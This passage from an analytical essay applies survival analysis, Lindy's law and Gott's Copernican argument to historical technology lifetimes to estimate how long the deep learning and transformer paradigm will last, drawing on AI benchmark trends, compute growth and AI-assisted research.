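Even the difference between the oldest paradigms and the rest is uncertain. Every paradigm in the list has been on the market for more than 60 years, so all can be compared over that period. Of the 8 introduced before 1850, 2 had a successor within 60 years, compared with 11 of the 17 introduced later. If the rate had never changed, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because the gaps between successive paradigms in a field depend on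 one another and the 1850 dividing line is arbitrary.

Some of the difference could also come from failures that were forgotten. A relay computer from 1939 left records, while a failed pumping engine from 1730 may not have. Adding the missing rivals to the early part of the list would split some of its long gaps into shorter ones.

Runs of fast gains do not appear to be getting shorter. The six measured runs that began before 1900 had a median length of 16.5 years, and the nine that began later had a median of about 20, allowing for two whose end dates are unknown. Two of the most recent runs, for the LED and the chip, were also the longest, at about 50 years each. These figures depend on a threshold of 3% a year and on which technologies left performance records, so they do not establish that runs have lengthened.

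The introduction date therefore gives little reason to discard the older cases, at least those since 1850. The definition of a successor matters more. For paradigms introduced since 1850, the median gap is 33 years if every new principle counts as a successor and 59 years if only lasting ones count.

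## Turning a list of lifetimes into a probability

A forecaster can estimate how long a current paradigm will last from a list of old and new ones. The forecaster chooses comparable cases, lists both those that have ended and those that haven't, estimates what share survived to each age, and then looks only at those that lasted at least as long as the current paradigm has so far.

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott predicts how long Bill Clinton would remain US president. On 27 May 1993, Clinton had been in office for 127 days. Gott compared his presidency with the 41 earlier ones, excluding William Henry Harrison's because it had lasted less than 127 days. The remaining 40 implied, with 95% confidence, that Clinton would serve between 72 and 4,295 more days. Gott then added the two-term limit, the fixed date for leaving office, and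 past rates of re-election, death and resignation, which narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served 2,795 more days. For a technology, physical limits and rivals under development constrain the prediction as the constitutional rules did for Clinton.

### Choosing and listing the cases

The cases in a comparison class should end in the same kind of event and be similar in scope. In a thesis at the University of Victoria, Mischa Fisher estimated survival curves for lines of Intel and AMD processors introduced between 1971 and 2014. Those lifetimes would help predict when a chipmaker will drop a product line, but not when the silicon chip will be replaced.

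If a paradigm's life ends when the next one in its table appears, even one that later failed, its lifetime is an introduction gap. For the 25 dated paradigms in the tables for lighting, engines, computing and transport, the gaps in years are 3, 3, 4, 9, 14, 22, 24, 27, 33, 36, 45, 49, 59, 61, 61+, 61+, 64, 64, 66+, 69, 70, 76, 96, 123+ and 136+, where a plus sign again marks the unfinished ones.

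### A survival curve by hand

In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to use unfinished cases without guessing when they will end. At each age at which some paradigm gains a successor, one calculates the share of the cases under observation that pass that age without one. The survival curve S(t), the share still without a successor after t years, is the product of these shares:

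S(t) = (1 − d1/n1) × (1 − d2/n2) × …

Here n is the number of cases still under observation just before a given age, and d is the number that end at that age. The product includes every age up to t at which a case ends. An unfinished case counts in n up to its present age and then drops out, so it contributes only the years it is known to have lasted.

No unfinished case drops out in the first 60 years, so until then the calculation is simple counting. Thirteen of the 25 paradigms had a successor by year 59, which leaves 12, or 48%, without one.

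| Age | Cases under observation | Successors arriving | Share passing this age | Share still without a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 44% |
| 64 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 34% |
| 69 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 29% |
| 70 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 23% |
| 76 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 17% |
| 96 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 11% |

The median gap is 59 years, where the curve drops below 50%. Leaving out the five unfinished cases would have given a median of about 40 years. The curve never reaches zero because the two longest gaps are unfinished, and beyond 76 years it is based on three cases.

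The same method works for runs of fast gains. The tables give 15 such runs at the 3% threshold. Three are unfinished or have no known end: the chip (52+ years), the electric car (8+) and the piston airliner (26+). The median run is 19 years, a third of the median gap.

| Years since the start | Still without a successor (25 gaps) | Still improving fast (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 72% |
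| 20 | 80% | 36% |
| 30 | 68% | 27% |
| 40 | 60% | 18% |
| 50 | 52% | 9% |

To use either curve for a paradigm that has already lasted t years, divide the share that survives to the later age by the share that survived to the present one:

chance of lasting x more years = S(t + x) / S(t)

S(20) is 80%. The curve falls to 60%, three-quarters of that, at 36 years, so a paradigm introduced 20 years ago has a 25% chance of being succeeded within the next 16 years. The curve falls below 40%, half of S(20), at 64 years, so the median remaining time is 44 years. For a run of fast gains that has just passed 20 years, the median remaining time is only 11 years.

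### Three assumptions about the hazard rate

A curve drawn from so few cases has large steps and ends where the data end, so forecasters often replace it with a formula. The formula requires an assumption about the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a paradigm ends, given that it has lasted until then.

If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of lasting x more years is exp(−x/m), where m is the mean lifetime. This doesn't depend on age, so a new paradigm and an old one have the same prospects. The median remaining time is 0.693m, and there is a 25% chance that the paradigm ends within 0.288m. If m is 27.5 years, the mean gap from Sood and colleagues' five lighting technologies, these times are 19 years and 8 years. Radioactive atoms behave this way, and *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) finds that even-toed hoofed mammals do too, with old species no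 more likely to die out than young ones. It adds that the environment still affects which species disappear.

If the hazard rate falls with age, survivors have better prospects the longer they last. The best-known version is Lindy's law, which the philosopher Toby Ord traces in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) to a 1964 anecdote about comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave the law its name. In its median form, a thing that has lasted t years has even odds of lasting t more, and

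chance of lasting x more years = t / (t + x)

The hazard rate at age t is then 1/t, so there is a 25% chance that the paradigm ends within another t/3. *The Lindy Effect* (Cook, 2012) applies a falling hazard to technologies, whereas atoms have a constant hazard and people have a rising one.

In another form of Lindy's law, the average remaining life equals the current age, t. The chance of lasting x more years is then (t / (t + x))². A few very long lives raise the average, so the median remaining time is only 0.41t. As Ord points out, the two forms cannot both be true, so a forecaster who uses the law has to choose one.

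If the hazard rate rises with age, older paradigms have less time left on average. Human death rates double about every ten years after age 35 (Richmond and Roehner, 2015, *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law*). A gentler assumption is that the hazard grows in proportion to age, which gives a survival curve of exp(−(t/s)²), where s is 1.13 times the mean. The table below uses a mean of 27.5 years for both the constant and the rising hazard. Each cell gives the time within which a paradigm has a 25% chance of ending, followed by the median.

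| Present age | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (Lindy's law) | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8, 19 | 3, 10 | 9, 18 |
| 20 years | 8, 19 | 7, 20 | 6, 13 |
| 40 years | 8, 19 | 13, 40 | 3, 8 |

At 20 years the choice of assumption hardly matters for the 25% point. At 40 it changes the median fivefold.

The usual argument for a hazard that rises with age is that a paradigm gets closer to a physical limit. The US Department of Energy's *2019 Lighting R&D* (2020) puts the practical limit for white LEDs that use phosphors at 255 lumens per watt. If LEDs kept improving at their past rate of 13% a year, they would get there in a year and a half from 210, the EU's threshold for its top class of lamps. But the hazard depends on the distance to the limit, and age is only a rough guide to that. Reaching a limit also ends fast gains without necessarily producing a successor.

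The 25 gaps allow a crude test of whether the hazard rate changes with a paradigm's age. Dividing the number of successors by the number of years that paradigms spent in each age range gives a rate of 1.3% a year for the first 30 years, 1.2% for the next 30, and 4.2% between 60 and 90. The rate looks constant for 60 years and then seems to rise, though the rise is based on six successors. Over all ages, 20 successors arrived in 1,275 paradigm-years, which gives a mean gap of 64 years and a median remaining time of 44 years. That median is more than double the one from the five lighting technologies. For a 20-year-old paradigm, switching between the three assumptions changes the median less than switching between the two lists does.

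### Gott's argument

In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and predicted with 50% confidence that it would stand for between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. He published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The method uses no comparison class and gives the median form of Lindy's law.

The argument's premise is that an observer has no reason to think the present moment is special. But Gott would not use the method at a wedding, because guests are there to see the marriage begin. Technology may often be similar, since people tend to ask how long a paradigm will last when it is new and exciting or when it seems to be failing.

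If the moment is not special, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's total life T. The chance that no more than a fraction X of that life has passed is then X, so there is a 50% chance that the thing is in the first half of its life. This is uncontroversial for a large group of things observed at a random moment. For example, about half of all dogs alive today are in the first half of their lives.

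Algebra turns the statement about fractions into one about years. If at most a fraction X of the life has passed, the remaining time is at least (1/X − 1) times the present age, t. Setting this minimum equal to x gives X = t / (t + x).

The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), objects to the last step, which applies the formula to one thing whose age the observer knows. Knowing the age rules out shorter total lifetimes, but the probabilities of longer ones depend on what the observer already believed about such things. The correct formula is S(t + x) / S(t), which equals Gott's only for one particular survival curve. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, picked the six that were over ten, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of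 doing so, and Caves offered him two-to-one odds. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had doubled its age.

Gott replies that the oldest dogs are special by definition and that his rule applies to a random dog. He expected his 95% range, from 1/39 to 39 times the present age, to be right for 22 to 24 of the dogs. He thereby answers the bet but concedes much of Caves's point, because a forecaster almost always knows the age of the thing being forecast.

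The two also disagree about a Bayesian version of the argument. Gott starts from a "vague" prior, in which the probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T, so that no timescale is favoured. Observing something at a random point in its lifetime multiplies this by another 1/T, which gives his formula. Caves objects that long-lived things are more likely to be in progress at any given moment, which multiplies the prior by T and cancels the second factor. Gott accepts this correction where the distribution of lifetimes is known, but not where its scale is unknown. Both use the same mathematics but differ on what the 1/T prior describes. Gott's formula follows if the prior describes things already known to be in progress. If it describes all things, before anyone has checked whether they are in progress, the formula fails because the forecast has no finite median.

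Caves and Gott disagree less in practice than this suggests. Caves accepts Gott's rule for a phenomenon with no identifiable timescale, and Gott accepts that a forecast based on earlier cases may be more accurate than his own. Since a list of 25 past gaps gives a timescale, neither should prefer Gott's rule for technological paradigms.

Gott's tests do not change this. Of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York when his paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95% range, according to Ord. The range covers a factor of 1,521, however. For a 20-year-old paradigm it runs from six months to 780 years. The claim that matters more to a forecaster is that half of all cases last as long again, and the list of gaps can test it:

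| Age reached | Share that lasted as long again | Lindy's law | Constant hazard, mean 64 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 95% | 50% | 85% |
| 20 years | 75% | 50% | 73% |
| 30 years | 71% | 50% | 62% |
| 40 years | 29% | 50% | 53% |

Lindy's law underestimated the remaining life of young paradigms and overestimated that of old ones. Ord explains how a rule that is right on average can do this. If someone estimated every year that each living person would live as many more years as they had already lived, half the estimates would be too high and half too low, whatever the true death rates. The rule is well calibrated in that sense, but individual estimates may be very wrong.

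### Between Gott's rule and a long list

Ord shows that Lindy's law can hold for things that do not change as they age, whereas the writer Nassim Taleb treats it as a sign that things grow more robust by surviving shocks. In Ord's argument, a thing has a constant but unknown hazard rate k, and every value up to some high maximum seems equally likely at first. Each year of survival makes the high values less likely. If the thing has lasted t years, averaging over the possible values, weighted by how likely each now is, gives a chance of lasting x more years that approaches t / (t + x), which is Lindy's law.

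This calculation extends to past cases. If earlier paradigms had the same unknown hazard rate, and n of them ended in a total of Y years, then

chance of lasting x more years = [(Y + t) / (Y + t + x)]^(n + 1)

With no past cases, n and Y are zero and the formula reduces to Lindy's law. With the 20 successors in 1,275 years, a 20-year-old paradigm has a median remaining time of 43 years, almost the same as under a known constant hazard. The median grows linearly with age, and *The Median Residual Lifetime* proves that only this family of curves has that property. Each year survived adds a year to the median if there are no past cases, but only about 12 days with the 25 gaps. So the more past cases a forecaster has, the more the forecast should depend on them rather than on the paradigm's age.

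The formula assumes that every paradigm has the same hazard rate. If rates differ, paradigms with higher rates tend to end first, so the average rate among the survivors falls with age even though no single paradigm's rate does. Age is then more informative than the 12-day figure implies.

### Errors in the list

A narrower comparison class may be more relevant, but it has fewer cases. Of the paradigms that lasted at least 20 years, this many had a successor before they reached 30:

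| Field | Reached 20 years | Successor in the next ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Engines | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Computing | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Transport | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| All four | 20 | 3 | 15% |

A forecaster who used only engines would put the chance of a successor within ten years at zero, and one who used only lighting would put it at 40%. Neither figure is reliable. If the true chance were 45%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the five engines had a successor within ten years. Even the full list gives only a rough estimate that 68% of paradigms last 30 years, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

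Grouping narrow paradigms into broader ones raises the estimated time between successors. If the four piston engines count as one paradigm and the two kinds of turbine plant as another, the list still covers 1,275 years but includes only 16 successors, so the mean gap rises from 64 years to 80. The paradigm being forecast and those in the list therefore need the same level of detail.

The 25 gaps are also not independent. The internal combustion engine ended the gaps of both the railway, through the petrol car, and the steamship, through the motor ship. The gas turbine ended those of the piston airliner and the steam turbine. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (c − 1)r, where c is the number of cases per group and r is the correlation between them. If each of the four fields is a group and the correlation is 0.2, the 25 gaps count as about 12 independent ones, and the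 18-point margin widens to 26. Asking whether each paradigm lasted ten more years, in every year of its life, and counting each answer as a new case would be a worse mistake than treating the 25 gaps as independent.

Lists drawn from memory favour technologies that lasted. If equal numbers of paradigms last 20 and 60 years, and new ones start at a steady rate, three-quarters of those in use at any moment will be ones that last 60 years. A list of paradigms in use today would therefore overstate the average lifetime. Choosing cases by their date of introduction avoids this, but only if records of the short-lived ones survive.

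Conditioning on age can reduce the error from leaving short-lived paradigms off the list. If the list omits ten paradigms that each lasted under ten years, the true share reaching 20 years is 57% (20 of 35) instead of 80%. The forecast for a paradigm that is already 20 years old stays the same, because none of those ten reached that age. Conditioning cannot correct for forgotten successors, which would have split some of the long gaps.

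## Estimating how long the deep learning paradigm will last

To forecast from past cases, a forecaster needs to know the present paradigm's age, and people disagree about how old the paradigm behind today's artificial intelligence (AI) is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude combine inventions from several decades, so a forecaster can count the paradigm's age from any of them.

### When the clock starts

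All these systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units linked by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's answers improve. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates neural networks to the 1950s, networks with several layers to 1967, and modern deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, to 2010. One reader who replied to him chose 1986 instead, when a paper in *Nature* popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Another chose 2012, when a network called AlexNet showed that GPUs could train much larger networks than before.

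Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It relies on attention, a calculation that lets each word in a text draw information from the others. Large language models (LLMs) are transformers first trained to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, a stage called pretraining. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much LLMs improve with scale. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, counts as the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, taught them to work through a problem in steps before answering.

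| What counts as the paradigm | Starting event | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Perceptron, 1958 | 68 years |
| Networks with several layers | Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years |
| Backpropagation | *Nature* paper, 1986 | 40 years |
| Deep learning | Alexander's date, 2010, or AlexNet, 2012 | 16 or 14 years |
| Transformers | Google's paper, 2017 | 9 years |
| Scaled pretraining | GPT-3, 2020 | 6 years |
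| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | o1-preview, 2024 | 2 years |

If a paradigm is one working principle, most of these are not separate paradigms. Nearly every leading system since 2012 adjusts the weights of a layered network by backpropagation, and the transformer is a new way of arranging the units, much as Watt's condenser was a new part for a piston engine. But the list of 25 past gaps counts Watt's engine separately from Newcomen's, so at that level of detail both deep learning and the transformer can count as separate cases. Reasoning models are harder to justify as a separate case because they are transformers with an extra stage of training, more like the gas mantle, which improved existing gas lighting.

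Backpropagation is about 30 years old and the transformer about seven, counting from first commercial use as in the past cases. American banks were already using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, and Google added a transformer to its search engine in 2019.

### Whether the gains are still fast

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, slightly above what a rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score in September 2024 would give.

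Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration is real by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four records and checking how well each curve predicted held-back data. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth record, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch warns that laboratories have concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

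METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 its *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If measured horizons stop rising, the cause could therefore be a lack of longer tasks rather than a halt in progress.

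None of these scores has a natural zero, so a yearly percentage gain means little for them. Algorithmic efficiency does have a meaningful yearly rate, because it measures how much less computing power, or compute, a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on next-word prediction has fallen 700-fold in seven years. That gain of 94% a year is far above the 3% threshold for fast gains in lamps and engines, and faster than the gain in any domain in the MIT data. Deep learning's run of fast gains has therefore lasted at least 14 years and is continuing.

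The threshold of 3% a year is so low that efficiency gains could become thirty times slower before the run ended. Long before then, users would notice whether the paradigm had changed.

### How much comes from compute and how much from ideas

Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. In a regression that Cunningham and colleagues ran on Epoch's data, each doubling of training compute was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points on the ECI. If better algorithms count the same as more compute, the growth rates of the two can be added, and each one's share of the total is its contribution. The table assumes that compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

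| Estimate of yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share of progress from compute | Implied ECI gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 62% | 16 points |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 58% | 17 points |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 55% | 18 points |
| 10 times (all stages, newest estimate) | 40% | 25 points |

The ECI's actual gain of 14 or 15 points a year fits the lower estimates best, which would mean that compute supplies somewhat more than half of the progress. It could also mean that compute has grown more slowly since 2024, but public figures for that period are scarce. The role of data also makes the division less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in collecting and filtering data.

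Compute and ideas may also depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped most at large scale. In an extreme version, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stopped growing, better algorithms would soon stop helping, and capability would level off at T². Observers could then think the paradigm had run out of ideas when progress had stalled for lack of compute.

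### Scott Alexander's argument

Alexander's post is for people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. By Lindy's law, the transformer, which is nine years old, has even odds of lasting nine more years before something equally revolutionary appears, and deep learning, which is sixteen, has even odds of lasting sixteen more. The same rule gives a 25% chance of a successor to transformers within three years and to deep learning within five. Alexander notes that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI without a new paradigm think it will take about as long. He treats the figures as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon join them.

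Several of Alexander's readers objected to the law. Applying it in 2018, he would have expected one more year. Someone applying it to the 1967 network in 2007 would have expected another forty years, and to deep learning in 2011, one more year. Another reader suggested using the gap between advances, and the gap before deep learning was over forty years. Alexander answered that he wants the average time between breakthroughs and would give more weight to recent ones, in case conditions have changed.

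That answer uses a different method from Lindy's law. His list has six advances, the last two being chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If the first dates from 1958, five more arrived in the next 68 years, or one every 13.6 years on average. At a constant rate, there is a 25% chance of another within four years and a 50% chance within nine and a half, almost exactly his figures for transformers. However, the result depends on the list, and its recent advances look smaller than the old ones. Training a chatbot on human feedback is a minor change compared with inventing the neural network. Giving more weight to recent entries could therefore make the next paradigm seem closer than it is.

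The next step in the argument, from a new paradigm to AGI, is weaker. If the transformer falls short of AGI, the advance after it might too. If advances arrive on average every 13.6 years, there is a 25% chance of seeing one more within about four years, but it takes about 13 years to reach a 25% chance of seeing two more.

Alexander also assumes that a growing number of researchers will offset the difficulty of finding new ideas. Bloom and colleagues found that this happened in computer chips for over forty years. But more researchers will only help find a successor if some of them look for one. One reader complained that LLMs were absorbing all the money. Another replied that Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun, Mira Murati and David Silver had each raised more than a billion dollars for companies pursuing something else, but conceded that Murati's was the weakest example. Her company, Thinking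 Machines, released a model called Inkling in July 2026, and Epoch's index ranks it among the ordinary chatbots, 13 points behind Anthropic's best model of that month. The other three companies are still evidence that investors will back alternatives, though the second reader expected most of these companies to fail or change direction.

### What happens if scaling stops working

Alexander forecasts that if scaling hit a wall, laboratories would need only a few months to get past it. This assumes that a successor would catch up quickly. He argues that it would, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the laboratories have already done.

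Laboratories have the capacity to search for a successor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Outsiders don't know how much of the experimental compute went to replacements for the transformer. One of Alexander's readers doubted that investors would fund a successor through a decade of catching up, and thought universities would first have to bring it to the level of GPT-2.

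GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Models without reasoning were then improving by only about 6 points a year. In December 2024 o1 scored 142.7, which was 7.5 points above the best model without reasoning and equal to fifteen months of progress at the slower pace. Reasoning models thus arrived soon after a slow period, started well ahead and improved faster. That fits Alexander's forecast, but they kept the transformer and its pretraining, so they are better evidence of how quickly laboratories can repair a paradigm than of how quickly they can replace one.

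The other test concerns delay. A reader, citing press reports, noted that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first successful new base model since GPT-4.5 fourteen months earlier. A base model is what pretraining produces, before later stages refine it. If the reports are right, OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 16 points, from o1 to GPT-5.4 Pro, on older base models. Refinement can therefore keep scores rising for a year or more after pretraining hits a wall, which gives a laboratory time to look for a way around it. The same reader expected a delay of six to twelve months spread across the industry instead of a sudden stop. Another expected an economic crash, with investment falling by orders of magnitude until a new idea revived it.

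### Research effort and AI's own contribution

Staff numbers at the leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and global AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculations that total research effort triples every year. These rates are much higher than the 35% a year that earlier examples used for a research boom. Starting from the same level, three years of tripling add up to as much research as about 17 years of 4% growth.

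Lindy's law gives absurd results if a paradigm's age is measured by the effort spent on it. A paradigm would then have even odds of absorbing as much effort again as it already has, which takes less than eight months when effort triples every year. At almost any time since 2022, the rule would have predicted that a successor to the transformer would arrive soon. It would have given the transformer a one in eight chance of surviving three years in which effort doubled each year, and a one in 27 chance if effort tripled each year.

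AI systems now supply some of the effort themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect what the laboratories report:

- Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by its models and its staff, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
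- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures come from companies that sell the models, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

They ask whether AI research could speed itself up without any growth in staff or compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. That requires

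return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1. Each unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency adds 6.5 points on the ECI. For the product of the three factors in the loop to exceed 1, each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025. If engineers became four times as productive over that period, the gain was about 9% per point. The loop is thus at roughly 0.6 of the required strength, or less if the survey overstated the gain.

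A loop below the threshold still affects the effort clock. In a model of this kind with constant elasticities, a loop of 0.6 would eventually multiply the effect of any outside increase in effort by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop has been getting stronger, but they see several ways it could stall. AI might improve only some of the algorithms that training needs, and some of those have little room to improve. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, can at most double its speed.

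### Estimates by start date, hazard and clock

The table combines four starting dates with three ways of treating the hazard rate. The last column measures the past gaps by research effort instead of calendar time. It assumes that research in the old fields grew by 4% a year and that AI research will triple every year for three more years and then stay level. Each cell gives the number of years within which a successor has a 25% chance of appearing, followed by the number for a 50% chance.

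| Start of the clock | Lindy's law | Constant hazard (mean gap 64 years) | 25 past gaps | 25 past gaps, effort clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 13, 40 | 18, 44 | 21, 29 | 3, 4 |
| Deep learning, 2012 | 5, 14 | 18, 44 | 22, 50 | 3, 8 |
| Transformers, 2017 | 3, 9 | 18, 44 | 27, 55 | 4, 10 |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 0.7, 2 | 18, 44 | 22, 57 | 3, 10 |

A hazard that rises with age gives 27 and 48 years for deep learning, close to the past gaps in calendar time. The choice of clock matters much more. For transformers, the effort clock and Lindy's law give almost the same numbers, but this is a coincidence because Lindy's law uses no past cases and the effort clock depends on a guess about how fast old fields grew.

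The bottom row is the least useful because reasoning models are much narrower than most of the paradigms in the list. Its median of 57 years reflects the history of steam engines and railways more than that of training methods. The top row's estimates are also weak because they rest on the few past paradigms that lasted forty years.

The end of deep learning's fast gains and the arrival of its successor are separate events. Of the past runs of fast gains that reached 14 years, a quarter ended within about five more years and half within 14 more. That gives deep learning a median of 14 more years of fast gains, while the median for a successor's arrival is 50 years away. Taken literally, these medians imply decades of slow progress in between, far longer than Alexander's few months of confusion. If time is measured by effort instead, and effort keeps tripling without interruption, the medians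 fall to three years and five years, leaving about two years of slow progress.

### Whether deep learning needs a successor

LeCun, whose early networks read handwritten digits, thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), in the French magazine *Alliancy*, quotes him calling LLMs "not a viable path". Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He added that current models generalise far worse than people. The critic Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with older methods that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

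Much of this case concerns learning after training. A person can learn a new task from a few examples and remember it, while an LLM's weights stay fixed once its developer releases it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a new benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience. It reports that AI struggles to do so. If this weakness comes from the architecture, better training will not remove it. Several of Alexander's readers attributed it to the architecture, while others argued that developers freeze the weights for commercial reasons, since customers want a consistent product.

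Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which depends on transformers, betting on a new architecture that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the networks that led language processing before 2017. Dubach also cites a proof about the computation that attention requires, which grows with the square of the text's length. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) compare the time and memory that alternatives need and discuss where they may surpass pure transformers. An architecture that processed long texts more efficiently would succeed the transformer, but it would still be deep learning.

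Alexander holds that no successor is necessary while LLMs keep getting better results from scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports the claim that results are improving. The leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. But benchmark gains cannot show whether more scale will solve the remaining problems, and the gains are largest where answers are easy to check.

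### The bet on transformers

The computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a transformer-like model will still hold the best results on most benchmarked language processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bets that it will, and Rush bets that it won't. A copy of Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market that simulates the wager, shows a 64% chance that transformers win. A copy of Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) shows 98%, from 19 forecasters. Neither copy gives the date of its figure.

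As of October 2026, with less than three months left in the bet, Frankle looks likely to win. The past cases would have favoured him when the bet began in 2022. Of the 22 paradigms that went five years without a successor, 21 went more than nine and a half years without one, which will be the transformer's age in January. Under Lindy's law, his chance would have been only 52%.

The wording also helps him, because "transformer-like" is vague. One of Alexander's readers recalled that Alibaba's Qwen3.6 uses attention for about a quarter of its architecture and a method that needs less compute for the rest. If such hybrids count, he could win even if most of the transformer's original design had been replaced. The bet is also about which architecture leads, so a successor could already be on sale without affecting the result, as long as it wasn't leading.

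### Why forecasters choose different histories

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to beliefs about history. Those they call transformationalists, who think AI will soon remake society, tend to take the microchip as their model. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil did, and Altman has written of "Moore's Law for everything". Sceptics choose other comparisons. Theodore Modis often compares technologies to animal populations, which stop growing when food runs short, and economists often start from the slowdown in productivity growth. Daron Acemoglu limits his forecast of AI's economic effects to ten years.

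Each camp has made forecasts that failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal output, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but it is now about 92% and rising. Surveys of experts are not reliable either. Nick Bostrom used them in his book *Superintelligence*, but in one survey only 31% of those asked responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run.

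Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone taking a position in the debate must answer three questions that no experiment can settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it is reasonable to forecast, and whether growth will be exponential, linear or fading. They are right that the choice of comparison often comes first. In the table of estimates, moving the start of deep learning by two years changes little, but measuring time by research effort instead of calendar years cuts the median from 50 years to 8. Still, evidence could test some of the assumptions. Better records of past research spending would show whether effort predicts lifetimes, and laboratories could publish how much they spend on alternatives to the transformer.

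### Where AI differs from lamps and engines

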